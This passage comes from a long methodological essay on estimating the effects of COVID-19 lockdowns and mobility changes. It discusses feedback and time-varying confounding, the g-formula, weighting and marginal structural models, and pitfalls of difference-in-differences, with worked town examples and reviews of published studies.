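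The researchers also simulated the spring with individual policies removed, while still letting people become more careful as cases rose. They estimate that the country would have had 37 percent more cases by the start of June without stay-at-home orders (90 percent confidence interval 6 to 63) and 40 percent more by the end of May without business closures (17 to 78). In some versions of the model with other delays and controls, the data were also consistent with effects close to zero for either policy.

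### Contacts, county by county

Arnon, Ricco and Smetters (2020), in *Epidemiological and Economic Effects of Lockdown*, studied the same months with daily data for counties, and attributed far less of the change in behaviour to orders. Their outcome is the contact rate, the probability of being physically close to someone from another household. They estimated it from phone data on proximity to other devices, time at home and distance travelled. In simplified form, their model is

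ln κ = ωX + φP + ρc.

Here κ is the contact rate, and P indicates whether a county was under a school closure, a stay-at-home order or a closure of all nonessential businesses. The variable c is roughly the logarithm of the county's confirmed cases to date, so ρ measures fear of the local outbreak. The researchers call ωX precaution. It is meant to capture general fear of the pandemic, and it varies by day and by county characteristics such as age, industry and voting.

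The study compared counties before and after each order with counties not under that order at the time. Contacts fell by more than 10 percent within two days of the announcement of a stay-at-home order, by 5 to 10 percent in the week after a school closure, and by about 5 percent after a business closure. Roughly half of the effect of stay-at-home orders and school closures remained after thirty days. A doubling of a county's confirmed cases also reduced contacts by about 4 percent (ρ = −0.054).

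These effects are small beside the overall collapse. By mid-April the contact rate had fallen by almost 85 percent. Arnon and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the fall to precaution, 20 percent to local infection risk and only 7 percent to the three kinds of order. For the whole period from early March to the end of May, they estimate that orders reduced contacts by 9 percent on average, which was 12 percent of the total fall. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 9 percent, apparently confusing the two figures.)

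The researchers then used an epidemic model to simulate each state without the orders. They estimate that the orders prevented about a quarter of the confirmed deaths that would have occurred by 31 May, reducing the total from about 154,000 to 114,000. A small reduction in contacts can have this effect because it compounds. If each infected person infects 9 percent fewer people, there are 9 percent fewer infections in the first round of transmission and 25 percent fewer in the third.

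In the simulations, precaution had a much larger effect than official orders. About 10,000 more people would have died by the end of May if officials had issued every order a week later, compared with 242,000 more if the precautionary response had started a week later.

However, "precaution" includes a good deal of government action. The model separates out only three broad orders, so ωX includes official advice, bans on public events and narrower closures, such as those of restaurants. In the places with reliable records, about three quarters of the nonessential business closures followed such lesser measures. Connecticut, for example, closed gyms and cinemas on 16 March, shopping malls on 18 March and hairdressers on 19 March, before it closed all nonessential businesses on 20 March. The 7 percent therefore covers only those three kinds of order, and the share due to government as a whole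 was probably larger.

In a comment published with Arnon and colleagues' paper, Alessandra Fogli also objected that the model assumes an order has the same effect everywhere. If people in some counties comply more than in others, and compliance is related to the characteristics in X, the model can attribute part of the orders' effect to precaution. Fogli simulated 3,000 regions where precaution played no part in the decline and orders caused about 60 percent of it by the end. A model that assumed a uniform effect attributed about 65 percent of the decline to precaution and understated the contribution of orders by roughly two thirds.

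Fogli built the simulation to make the effect of orders depend strongly on the regional characteristic, so its results do not show how large the error was in the real data. But the concern is reasonable, because Arnon and colleagues include the Republican vote share among their regional characteristics, and Fogli cites evidence that this share is strongly correlated with compliance.

### Businesses on either side of a border

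*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) compared businesses on either side of jurisdictional borders. People on both sides of a county line read much the same news and face similar risks of infection, so differences in business activity between them are more likely to result from lockdown orders than differences between distant states are. According to Fogli's summary, the orders had a smaller effect than earlier research had suggested, and people's own choices played a larger role.

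This design deals well with shared fear, but if an order in one county also frightens residents of the next, business falls on both sides and the comparison misses that part of the effect. Customers may cross the county line to a shop that is still open, which makes the order seem to reduce activity more than it did. The comparison measures economic activity, and an order's effect on infections could be larger or smaller than its effect on business.

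### Did mandates or caution do more?

The best evidence that voluntary caution caused most of the fall in contacts is that they were already falling fast before there were many confirmed cases and before most of the broad orders. Arnon and colleagues attribute 80 percent of the fall in the middle two weeks of March to precaution. Maloney and Taskin, in a study that Chernozhukov and colleagues cite, found that visits to workplaces fell by 60 percentage points. Information about cases explained 40 of those points and policies about 8. The New York subway and the Omicron wave also suggest that people can change their behaviour a lot without broad new orders.

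Defenders of mandates can accept most of this and still reply that the narrower measures of mid-March, which Arnon and colleagues count as precaution, were official acts too. When orders bring cases down, people can also become less afraid and go out more, which offsets part of the orders' effect and makes them look less successful. Even the low estimates of the effect on contacts imply tens of thousands of lives saved. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' version without national counts, policies explain more than half of the fall in mobility.

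Studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Voluntary precaution dominated in mid-March, before most stay-at-home orders and business closures, but it faded in the second half of April. By the end of May it had largely disappeared in the most Republican-leaning counties but still reduced contacts by around 50 percent in the least Republican-leaning ones. A study that ends in mid-April will therefore find a smaller role for orders than one that runs to the end of May. Results also depend on the outcome measured, since the same orders can account for 12 percent of the fall in contacts and prevent 25 percent of deaths.

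The two sides also differ over orders that carry information. Suppose a business closure prompts a household to buy its groceries online, even though grocery stores remain open. Arnon and colleagues attribute this change to the order, and Chernozhukov and colleagues include it in β. That is right if the government would otherwise have said nothing. If it would otherwise have issued a strongly worded recommendation, as Sweden did, some of the change would have happened anyway, and only the rest is an effect of the order.

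Voluntary caution probably caused most of the initial fall in American mobility, and the orders probably still prevented many deaths. These data cannot separate the effects of caution and the orders more exactly, because the news, the narrower measures and the broad orders all arrived within about three weeks.

### A model without feedback

*The impact of containment policy and mobility on COVID-19 cases* (Jiao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied a structural equation model to Chile, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, using data for every sixth day from May 2020 to April 2022, 488 sets in all. The model combines several measurements into one underlying variable for containment, one for mobility and one for cases. In the model, containment can affect both mobility and cases, and mobility can affect cases, but cases cannot affect containment or mobility.

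The researchers expected more mobility to go with more cases, and the simple correlation between the two was +0.18. In the final model, however, the coefficient from mobility to cases was −0.29. The coefficient from containment to mobility was −0.84, and the direct one from containment to cases was −0.45. The indirect effect of containment on cases, through mobility, is therefore (−0.84) × (−0.29) = +0.24. Taken literally, containment increased infections by keeping people at home, which offset about half of its direct benefit.

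Adjusting for containment is enough to change the sign of the relation between mobility and cases, although Jiao and colleagues suggest that it changed because the final model dropped some of the mobility measurements, including time at home. The model's coefficients imply a weakly positive overall correlation of −0.29 + (−0.84) × (−0.45) = +0.09. The relation becomes negative only when the model holds containment constant.

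Reverse causality could easily produce this pattern. Among days with equally strict rules, much of the variation in mobility is voluntary, and people go out less when cases are high. Suppose that each unit of mobility adds 0.3 units of cases, each unit of cases reduces mobility by one unit, and the other influences on each have equal variance. A regression of cases on mobility would then give 0.3 − 0.65 = −0.35, by the simultaneity formula in the previous section. This estimate has the wrong sign and is close to the −0.29 that Jiao and colleagues report, although the assumed values are only illustrative.

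The researchers describe causal links that their model omits. They write that Israel's policies changed with the epidemic and that people who perceive a higher risk tend to take more protective measures. Their description of the model also mentions no delay between mobility and cases. If there is none, the model pairs each day's mobility with cases that mostly reflect earlier infections.

Explanations other than reverse causality are possible. Jiao and colleagues suggest that many Omicron infections went undetected while people were moving about freely. Trends over time may also have distorted the results, especially the coefficient from containment to cases. The variable for cases is based partly on the cumulative total, which can only rise, while containment loosened overall during the two years. The two would be negatively correlated even if containment had no effect.

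The model's fit to the data cannot establish whether containment and mobility affect cases or the reverse. Fit measures how well a model reproduces the observed correlations. Because each of the three underlying variables here is connected to the other two, a model with arrows running from cases to containment and mobility would fit equally well. To separate the two directions, the researchers would have needed to model earlier cases as an influence on containment and mobility, as Chernozhukov and colleagues do, or to use a method built for such feedback, such as a marginal structural model.

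## Adjusting for the case counts that triggered the measure

When past cases trigger a restriction, the obvious correction is to control for them by comparing places that had the same number of cases last week, only some of which then imposed the restriction. This can work well for a single restriction. But officials usually tighten and loosen rules over many weeks, so last week's cases partly result from earlier restrictions. Case counts are a time-varying confounder, which is a quantity that affects both the next restriction and the later outcome and may itself respond to earlier restrictions.

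The problem also arises in medical studies of zidovudine, an early HIV drug. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts both treatment with the drug and survival, and that earlier treatment affects the count. If analysts ignore the count, they may be comparing sicker patients with healthier ones, but if they hold it constant, they miss any benefit that earlier doses had by raising it.

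### Two restrictions with a case count in between

Suppose 1,000 similar towns each toss a coin to decide on a first restriction, A₁. It lowers the chance of high cases, L, from 0.8 to 0.4. Each town then decides on a second restriction, A₂, which it imposes with probability 0.75 if cases are high and 0.25 if they are low. Later harm is

Y = 50 + 100L − 20A₂,

where L, A₁ and A₂ equal 1 for "high" or "yes" and 0 otherwise. On average, the towns divide up as follows.

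| First restriction | Cases | Second restriction | Towns | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Yes | 150 | 130 |
| Yes | High | No | 50 | 150 |
| Yes | Low | Yes | 75 | 30 |
| Yes | Low | No | 225 | 50 |
| No | High | Yes | 300 | 130 |
| No | High | No | 100 | 150 |
| No | Low | Yes | 25 | 30 |
| No | Low | No | 75 | 50 |

If every town restricted both times, 40 percent would have high cases, and harm would average 50 + 40 − 20 = 70. If no town ever restricted, 80 percent would have high cases, and harm would average 50 + 80 = 130. The true effect of always restricting, compared with never restricting, is therefore −60. The first restriction accounts for 40 points of this reduction by preventing high cases, and the second accounts for the other 20.

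A raw comparison gives the wrong sign for the second restriction's effect. Harm averages about 112 in the 550 towns with the restriction and 83 in the 450 without it. This difference of +28 arises because towns with high case counts were more likely to impose the restriction.

A regression of harm on A₁, A₂ and L reproduces the formula exactly, with coefficients of 0, −20 and 100. The −20 is the correct effect of the second restriction, but the 0 misses the effect of the first, because the first makes no difference among towns with the same level of cases. The two restrictions together therefore appear to reduce harm by 20 instead of 60. Controlling for mobility when estimating the effect of a stay-at-home order is the same error.

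Leaving case counts (L) out of the analysis doesn't help. The 225 towns that restricted both times averaged 97, and the 175 that never restricted averaged 107, a difference of only −10. The analyst has to adjust for case counts because they influenced the second restriction, but can't do so by holding them constant, because the first restriction worked by changing them.

Holding cases constant can also introduce what *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and comparing only units that share its value can make those causes appear related. Suppose half the towns face a more contagious variant that nobody has detected. In those towns the chance of high cases is 1 without the first restriction and 0.6 with it. In the other towns it is 0.6 without the restriction and 0.2 with it. The averages across all towns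 are still 0.8 without it and 0.4 with it. The variant also adds 40 to later harm.

Among high-case towns, those that had imposed the first restriction are more likely to have the variant than those that had not (75 percent versus 62.5 percent), so the first restriction appears to add 5 to later harm. Among low-case towns, it appears to add 13. The true effect of the first restriction is still −40.

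### The g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986, the g-formula. For two restrictions it is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | a₁, l, a₂] × P(l | a₁),

where Y(a₁, a₂) is the harm a town would have under restrictions a₁ and a₂, and the sum runs over the possible levels of cases, l. The analyst first estimates how often cases are high after each choice of A₁. The next step is to estimate later harm for every combination of restrictions and cases. Finally, the analyst averages those harms, using the frequency of high cases that the chosen first restriction would produce.

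For towns that always restrict, the result is 0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 30 = 70. For towns that never restrict, it is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 130. The difference is −60, which is the correct effect. The formula uses the case counts while accounting for how the first restriction changes them. It also gives −60 when the hidden variant is present, because the variant affects cases and harm but does not directly influence the towns' decisions.

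The calculation soon becomes unmanageable with more periods. If cases are either high or low each week and restrictions are either on or off, ten weeks allow about a million histories, most of which would never occur in the data. Analysts therefore use equations to predict each week's cases from earlier cases and restrictions, and the results depend on those equations.

Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) warn of the null paradox in *Causal Inference in the Time of COVID-19*. Suppose mobility has no effect on later infections, but something unrecorded, such as the population's general health, affects both earlier and later infections. If an analyst controls for earlier infections, collider bias makes later infections appear to depend on mobility. In many nonlinear epidemic models, no choice of parameters can represent both this dependence and a zero effect. An analyst who uses such a model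 will find an effect where there is none, however much data they have.

### Weights and marginal structural models

In inverse probability weighting, the analyst estimates how likely each town was to make the choices it made, given its past, and weights the town by one divided by that probability. Towns that made unusual choices for their circumstances therefore count for more. The method doesn't require predicting each week's cases.

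In the example, a town that restricted both times despite low cases had a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 of doing so, so its weight is 1/0.125 = 8. A town that restricted both times and had high cases had a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so its weight is 1/0.375 = 2.67. The 75 low-case towns then count as 600 and the 150 high-case towns as 400, the same mix as if all 1,000 towns had restricted throughout. The average harm in this mix is 70. The same calculation for towns that never restricted gives an average harm of 130.

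Analysts usually prefer stabilised weights, which vary less. They multiply each weight by the probability of the same choices given only past restrictions:

W = Π P(Aₛ | past restrictions) / P(Aₛ | past restrictions and past cases),

where Π means that the ratios for all periods are multiplied together. The weights in the example then range from about 0.5 to 2.6, instead of 2.7 to 8, and the averages for the two groups are unchanged. If past cases had no influence on the restrictions, every stabilised weight would be 1.

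A marginal structural model is an equation for average harm under each possible sequence of restrictions. Here it could be

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂.

A weighted regression of harm on the two restrictions, without L, gives 130 − 40a₁ − 20a₂. With many periods, analysts often simplify the equation, for example by assuming that only the total number of restrictions matters. Here that would give −30 per restriction, which yields the correct effect of always restricting but doesn't show that the first restriction reduced harm twice as much as the second.

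### What the methods assume

According to *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, the g-formula, weighting and a third method, g-estimation, rest on essentially the same assumptions.

There must be no unmeasured confounding. At each step, once the analyst accounts for the recorded past, anything else that influenced the decision to restrict must be unrelated to later harm. The towns satisfy this because they acted only on L and chance. If some councils had also acted on warnings from local doctors that a bad week was coming, the weights would be wrong. An AI provider's logs may record more of what prompted a decision than a government's files do.

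Overlap, also called positivity, requires that the restriction was sometimes on and sometimes off at every level of past harm. Without it, some of the probabilities in the weights are zero.

Consistency means that a town's observed harm is the harm it would have had if someone had assigned it the same restrictions. This fails if one label covers different things. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues note in the acknowledgements to *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) that a trip to work and a trip to a bar both count as mobility but may carry different risks. The effect of "reducing mobility by 10 percent" then depends on which trips people give up. The usual form of the assumption also rules out interference, where one town's restriction affects another town's infections.

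### Why a strict trigger destroys overlap

Now suppose the towns impose the second restriction whenever cases are high and never when they are low. Every high-case town has a harm of 130 and every low-case town a harm of 50. These figures fit the true formula, but they fit others just as well:

| Formula for later harm | Effect of second restriction | Effect of always restricting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 80L | 0 | −32 |
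| 50 + 100L − 20A₂ | −20 | −60 |
| 50 + 180L − 100A₂ | −100 | −172 |

No amount of data can distinguish between these formulas, because L and A₂ are always equal. The g-formula requires the harm in high-case towns that did not restrict, and no such towns exist. A regression program will either drop one variable or report an answer that depends on a further assumption, such as a straight line relating harm to case counts above and below the threshold.

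A few exceptions to the rule don't help much. If towns follow it 99 percent of the time, only about 3 of the 300 low-case towns that imposed the first restriction will also impose the second. Each gets a weight of 200, and together they account for 60 percent of the estimate for towns that always restrict, so one unusual town could change the result substantially.

Los Angeles County's published threshold of 4,000 cases a day was a rule of this kind, as is an AI provider's policy of suspending every account at its third violation. A strict rule best supports the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, because the analyst knows exactly why each restriction began. When officials use discretion, similar places are more likely to make different choices, but possibly for reasons nobody recorded. Controlling for more of those reasons makes confounding less likely but worsens overlap.

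Some questions can still be answered when towns follow a strict rule. Towns that imposed the first restriction and then followed the rule averaged 82, and towns that skipped it and then followed the rule averaged 114. The difference of −32 is the effect of the first restriction when the rule is in force, and it is the same under all three formulas. *gfoRmula*, a paper on a software package for the g-formula, covers strategies like this, in which each decision depends on what has happened so far. But to compare two thresholds, the analyst needs places that used each of them, and the choice between them must not reflect hidden differences in risk.

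### Mobility and deaths in each American state

Bonvini and colleagues applied a marginal structural model to the first year of the pandemic. They studied mobility itself, whatever caused it to change. Their measure, A, is the share of mobile devices that stayed in the immediate area of their home, so a higher value means less mobility. They used weekly deaths instead of cases because testing changed a lot, especially early on. The data run from 15 February to 25 December 2020. They modelled each state separately so that fixed differences between states could not confound the results. This left about 40 observations per state.

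They derived the equation from a simple epidemic model in which each week's new infections equal the previous week's multiplied by a growth factor, and staying at home reduces that factor. Infections therefore depend on how much people have stayed at home in all the weeks so far. Deaths follow about four weeks later, which gives

E[log deaths in week t] = ν(t) + βMₜ.

Mₜ is the sum of A from the first week to four weeks before t. The curve ν(t) covers everything else that changes smoothly over time, such as better hospital treatment and growing immunity. The researchers then set the epidemic model aside and fitted only this equation, which avoids the null paradox. They used least squares with stabilised weights based on past deaths and mobility.

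The estimates of β were mostly negative, as expected if staying at home saves lives. If β is −4, an extra percentage point of devices at home in one week reduces expected deaths by about 4 percent in every week starting four weeks later. (A caption in the paper describes β as the change in log deaths for a one percent increase, but A is a fraction, so β is the change when A goes from 0 to 1.) Estimates for the large states were similar to or slightly larger than those from a detailed epidemic model by Unwin and colleagues. They were very different from the −0.54 that Chernozhukov and colleagues found for cases with structural equations. Bonvini and colleagues could not explain the gap but suggest that the different measure of mobility may have contributed, or that the other model attributed some of the effect of mobility to policies.

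They also estimated deaths under three alternative paths of mobility. In two of them, people followed the observed pattern one or two weeks earlier. In the third, called "stay vigilant", people went out more after staying at home peaked in week 9, but the increase was half as fast as it actually was. Acting earlier would have had a large effect in states with early epidemics, such as New York, New Jersey and Michigan, and a smaller one in states such as Tennessee. Staying vigilant would have more than halved the death toll in many states. New York was an exception, with an interval wide enough to include no effect. The state had already responded strongly, so more vigilance may have added little.

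The weights meant to correct for feedback made almost no difference to the estimates. In the data, mobility depended only weakly on past deaths. Feedback may have been unimportant, but deaths are a poor measure of what people were reacting to. By the time a local outbreak shows up in deaths, residents have had weeks to respond to case counts, full hospitals and the national news. The researchers left out cases and hospitalizations because the data were unreliable or hard to get, so they had to assume that past deaths were an adequate substitute. If that assumption is wrong, the weights are close to 1 because past deaths don't capture what people were responding to.

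### How much hidden confounding would it take?

Bonvini and colleagues got similar estimates from a simpler model, in which each week's deaths depend on the previous week's deaths and on mobility four weeks earlier, and from a version that first reconstructed infections from deaths instead of assuming a fixed four-week delay. The shape of the background trend mattered more. In a model that pooled all the states, β was −5.20 with a straight-line trend in one part of the equation and −2.83 with the most flexible trend they tried. A more flexible trend can explain more of the rises and falls in deaths, which leaves less to attribute to mobility. In Texas, the model's "stay vigilant" deaths exceeded actual deaths even in the early weeks, before the two paths of mobility diverged, which can only be an error in the fit.

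To allow for hidden confounders, they let each true weight differ from its estimate by up to a factor of Γ and found the largest and smallest possible β. In the example of the 1,000 towns, the effect of always restricting could be anywhere from −87 to −24 at Γ = 1.5, and zero becomes possible at about Γ = 1.9. These bounds are pessimistic because they describe the cases where the errors combine to move the result as far as possible. In the mobility study, the effect remained significant for most large and medium-sized states at Γ = 3.

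Bonvini and colleagues (2022) develop the theory behind such bounds and reexamine California, Florida, New York and Tennessee. Even if the weights were off by up to a factor of three, starting to stay at home two weeks earlier would still have saved lives in all four states, though only a few in Tennessee. These bounds account for hidden confounding but apparently not for sampling error, which is considerable with 40 observations. Confidence intervals for bounds of this type are hard to obtain, according to the paper.

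The factor of three applies to the product of the weekly ratios. Over 40 weeks, errors of less than 3 percent a week would be enough to reach it if they were all in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel out, but errors caused by a lasting influence, such as fear of the virus, might not.

Judging which values are plausible is also hard. The same paper's other example, on smoking and birth weight, had 53 recorded characteristics of the parents and pregnancy. When the researchers repeatedly dropped half of them, the probabilities behind the weights typically changed by a factor of up to about 1.20. The main effect of smoking lost significance at 1.25, so it would remain significant despite a hidden confounder about as strong as half the recorded ones. The mobility study had only past deaths and past mobility to drop, so it had no such benchmark. Overall, the mobility study gives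 good reason to believe that staying at home reduced deaths, but its estimates of the number of deaths prevented are much less secure.

### The county study

Nugent and Balzer (2022), in *A demonstration of Modified Treatment Policies to evaluate shifts in mobility*, found much weaker evidence. They studied 1,182 counties with at least 40,000 residents, which hold 90 percent of the American population, from June to mid-November 2020. They estimated how many fewer cases there would have been two weeks later if every county had been slightly less mobile in a given week, and did this for each of 24 weeks and ten mobility measures.

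A modified treatment policy is a change defined relative to what each unit did, such as 5 percentage points more people staying at home in each county than actually did. This requires less overlap than setting every county to the same level. The analysis only has to estimate what happens in similar counties with slightly less mobility, not what would happen if Manhattan became as quiet as a rural county. The researchers chose the largest shifts that did not give any county too much influence on the result.

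They used machine learning to adjust for more than 20 characteristics, including income, age, population density, the 2016 presidential vote, mask mandates and the previous week's case rate, without assuming linear relationships. Before adjustment, a 5-point increase in Facebook's measure of people staying in one place in the week of 28 September was associated with 16.0 fewer cases per 100,000 residents two weeks later. After adjustment, the difference was 4.5 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.0). For the week of 1 June, the difference shrank from 3.2 to 0.7, and the adjusted interval included zero. None of the ten measures showed a consistent association after adjustment, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

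Nugent and Balzer suggest that one reason for the change is that less mobile counties may also have been more consistent about masks, for political reasons. An unadjusted comparison would then attribute the benefit of the masks to staying at home. They don't claim that mobility had no effect. They describe their results as associations because they had no data on factors such as how well people complied with the rules.

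### Reconciling the two studies

Bonvini and colleagues estimate the effect of a whole history of mobility, while Nugent and Balzer estimate the effect of a small change in a single week. If β is −4, keeping 5 percentage points more people at home for one week would reduce later deaths by 18 percent, but doing so for ten weeks would reduce them by 86 percent. So a weekly effect that is modest and hard to detect in noisy county data can add up to a large one.

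The county study adjusts for last week's cases, which widens the gap. A county that has stayed at home since spring may have few cases in September as a result. Comparing it only with other low-case counties removes this benefit from the estimate, just as controlling for L removed the benefit of the first restriction in the towns. The adjustment is right for estimating the effect of one more week at home, but it would be wrong for estimating the effect of having stayed at home all along. Nugent and Balzer write that a longitudinal analysis could give a fuller picture.

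Bonvini and colleagues also cover a different period. Their data include the spring of 2020, when mobility collapsed and then recovered, whereas the county study begins in June, when mobility varied much less from week to week. Large swings make an effect easier to detect. But people also began to wear masks, wash their hands and keep their distance that spring, so a model of one state over time may attribute some of those benefits to staying at home. The county study compares places in the same week, which removes the influence of national news, but differences between counties could still confound the results.

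A third study supports the first two of these explanations. Martin, Santacatterina and Díaz (2024), in *Non-parametric efficient estimation of marginal structural models with multi-valued time-varying treatments*, used county data from the first six months of the pandemic. They measured mobility eight times, three weeks apart, on a five-level scale from 0 to 4, and treated earlier cases and mask mandates as time-varying confounders. Each additional level of average mobility added 298 cumulative cases (95 percent confidence interval 255 to 340) to a baseline of 2,037. By this estimate, a county at the highest level throughout would have had 58 percent more cases than one at the lowest.

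The association with mobility remained after adjusting for past cases when the researchers looked at accumulated mobility in the early months. However, they used the analysis mainly to illustrate a new statistical method. They treated counties as independent, although neighbouring counties share state policies and infections spread between them, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. They also reported no unadjusted estimate to show how much the correction for feedback mattered.

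Mobility most likely had a real effect that accumulated over time, and simple comparisons between counties in the summer and autumn probably overstated how much any one week contributed. Weaknesses in the phone data may also have hidden some of the effect in the county study.

### When places infect one another

None of these three studies models infections that cross borders. If one county's restriction also protects the next county, comparing the two understates the benefit. *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) offers a method that lets each place's outcome depend on its neighbours' outcomes and its own previous one. The method also allows for hidden confounders if a small number of place-specific and time-specific factors can describe them.

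One study used a model with links between neighbouring counties to estimate the effect of vaccination on COVID-19 deaths in 3,014 counties over 115 weeks. The outcome was whether a county had more than 2 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents in a week, and the treatment was whether more than 30 percent of residents had been vaccinated two weeks before. For the period starting when the first county passed 30 percent, the model implies that about 40 percent of county-weeks would have exceeded the death threshold if no county had reached that vaccination level, and 35 percent if all of them had. Without the links between neighbours, the estimated reduction was 1 percentage point instead of 5.

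The fitted links between counties were stronger than the paper's mathematical guarantees allow, so the exact ratio should be read with some caution. The method also assumes that nobody assigns the treatment in response to observed outcomes, which is a more serious limit for triggered restrictions. That assumption may be tolerable for vaccination, which largely followed supply and eligibility rules, but it does not hold for a restaurant closure that begins when cases pass 4,000. A marginal structural model can handle such feedback if there is enough overlap, but in its usual form it assumes that places do not infect one another.

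## Comparing places that restricted with places that did not

The methods that adjust for past cases work only if the analyst has recorded everything that prompted each restriction. Difference-in-differences doesn't need a complete record. The analyst measures how much the outcome changed in a place that imposed a restriction, then subtracts the change over the same period in a place that did not. Differences between the two places that stay constant over time cancel out, even if nobody has measured them. Feng, Ganguli and colleagues (2024) call difference-in-differences the most popular method in health policy for estimating causal effects from observational data.

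Suppose a town lowers its speed limit and its road injuries fall from 50 to 40 a month, while injuries in the next town, which keeps its old limit, fall from 30 to 25. The estimated effect is −10 − (−5) = −5 injuries a month. This estimate can still be right if the first town was always more dangerous, but it depends on parallel trends, the assumption that injuries in both towns would have changed by the same amount without the new limit. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the limit, so researchers usually check whether injuries in the two towns followed parallel trends before the change.

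### How contagion breaks parallel trends

Suppose region A has 100 new cases a week, region B has 10, and both epidemics double every week. Region A then adopts a measure that does nothing. A week later it has 200 cases and region B has 20, so the estimate is

(200 − 100) − (20 − 10) = +90.

The analyst concludes that a useless measure caused 90 extra cases. A week later, the error has grown to 270 cases. If both epidemics were halving instead, the same measure would appear to have prevented 45 cases in its first week. Comparing cases per person removes the error only if region A also has ten times as many people as the other region.

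Rising cases trigger restrictions, so the places that restrict first tend to have the most cases. Comparing case counts will therefore tend to make restrictions look harmful while an epidemic grows and helpful while it shrinks.

Taking logarithms solves the problem in this example, because the logarithm of cases rises by 0.69 in both regions and the estimated effect is therefore zero. Counts of AI misuse may also need logarithms, since a product with 1,000 reports a month gains more reports than one with 100 when both grow by 10 percent.

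Many researchers nevertheless compared counts. *Parallel Trends in an Unparalleled Pandemic* (Feng and Bilinski, 2024) reviewed 29 difference-in-differences studies of COVID-19 that leading journals published from 2020 to 2022. Seventeen used the number or rate of cases or deaths, ten used logarithms, and two used the growth rate of cases. More than 85 percent gave no specific epidemiological reason for their choice.

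### What breaks the logarithmic version

Feng and Bilinski worked out what each choice assumes in the standard epidemic model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Expected new infections in the next period are

β × I × S/N,

where I is the number of infectious people and S/N is the susceptible share of the population. The contact rate, β, is the number of people each infectious person would infect per period if everyone were susceptible. The logarithm of new infections is therefore ln β + ln I + ln(S/N). If one region merely starts with more infectious people, the gap in logarithms stays constant. If it has a higher contact rate, the gap widens, because more infections in one period mean more infectious people in the next.

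Suppose cases double every week in the region that restricts and grow by 50 percent a week in the other. If we compare changes in log cases, a restriction with no effect appears to increase cases by 33 percent after one week (2/1.5 = 1.33) and by 78 percent after two. This error is especially likely when a case threshold triggers the restriction, because places where the virus spreads quickly tend to reach the threshold sooner.

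Immunity has the opposite effect. Suppose each infectious person would infect two others in a fully susceptible population, but 30 percent of region A has already recovered. Its cases grow by a factor of 1.4 a week, compared with 2 in a region that has hardly been infected. A useless measure in region A would then appear to prevent 30 percent of cases in the first week.

Voluntary caution can produce the same error without any immunity. Suppose cases double every week in both regions until region A reaches 200. Region A's residents then stay at home out of fear, and cases there grow by only 20 percent the next week, while region B's double again. If region A also issued a useless order at 200 cases, the order would appear to have prevented 40 percent of that week's cases (1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4). The residents and the officials reacted to the same number, as in the chain of causes that Chernozhukov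 and colleagues describe.

*On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (Gauthier, 2021) compares the American states that locked down first with those that never did. The states that locked down first had about three times as many confirmed cases per resident on 22 March 2020. Their growth rates were also about 50 percent higher. The first wave had ended by June in every state, including those without a lockdown, so something other than lockdowns must also have slowed the virus.

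The usual check on earlier trends can miss these differences. When two regions each report three or four cases a day, the counts are too small to show whether their contact rates differ by 20 percent. Feng and Bilinski, and separately Gauthier, warn that places can look alike at the start of a wave and diverge later even if no measure has any effect.

### Places at the same stage of an epidemic

Callaway and Li, whose work Feng and Bilinski extend, showed that in the standard epidemic model, the parallel trends assumption generally fails for case numbers unless both groups would have followed the same trajectory without the policy. They recommend comparing places that had similar numbers of current and past infections before the policy. If region A restricts at 100 cases a week, the best comparison is a region with 100 cases a week and the same level of immunity whose officials waited. If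 contact rates were also equal, we would expect cases in both regions to grow by the same amount without a restriction, for example to 200 a week.

They also point out that the problem affects economic outcomes that depend on the epidemic. For example, restaurant spending may fall further in a region with 200 extra cases than in one with 20, even without an order.

Gauthier notes that matching places on the state of the epidemic fails when contact rates differ between places and also change over time, as they do when residents respond differently to news. Matching on the whole history of cases could help, but Feng and Bilinski doubt that researchers could find close matches after several months of changing behaviour and vaccination. A strict trigger makes matching even harder, because every place that reaches the threshold restricts, leaving no unrestricted places in the same state for comparison.

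### Changing the outcome instead

Feng and Bilinski suggest comparing the contact rate itself. The table shows how similar two places must be for each outcome to give an unbiased estimate.

| Outcome | Starting cases | Contact rates | Past infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | Same | Same | Same or negligible |
| Logarithm of new cases | May differ | Same | Negligible |
| Growth in the logarithm | May differ | May differ by a constant ratio, under further conditions | Negligible |
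| Logarithm of the reproduction number | May differ | May differ by a constant ratio | Negligible |
| Logarithm of the contact rate | May differ | May differ by a constant ratio | May differ |

To estimate the contact rate, the analyst divides new infections by the product of the number of infectious people and the susceptible share of the population. This requires knowing how long people stay infectious and how many infections the authorities missed. The comparison is still biased if residents of the restricted region become more careful because cases there are high. Their caution changes the ratio between the two regions' contact rates, and the analyst attributes that change to the restriction.

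Outcomes that require fewer assumptions can make an effect harder to detect. Feng and Bilinski simulated 50 regions, half of which changed their contact rate in week 9. When the change added 5 percent to infections over six weeks, analyzing growth rates detected the effect 80 percent of the time, while analyzing any of the other four outcomes detected it more than 95 percent of the time. When the restricted regions had a contact rate 10 percent higher from the start, only the comparison of contact rates avoided excess false positives. Effects were about as easy to detect with logarithms as with raw counts, so Feng and Bilinski recommend logarithms as the default.

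They then reanalysed two mask studies. Massachusetts stopped requiring masks in schools on 28 February 2022. Of the 72 school districts studied, 70 soon dropped their own mandates, while Boston and Chelsea kept theirs until June. The original study of these districts compared case rates and found 45 extra cases per 1,000 students and staff where masks became optional.

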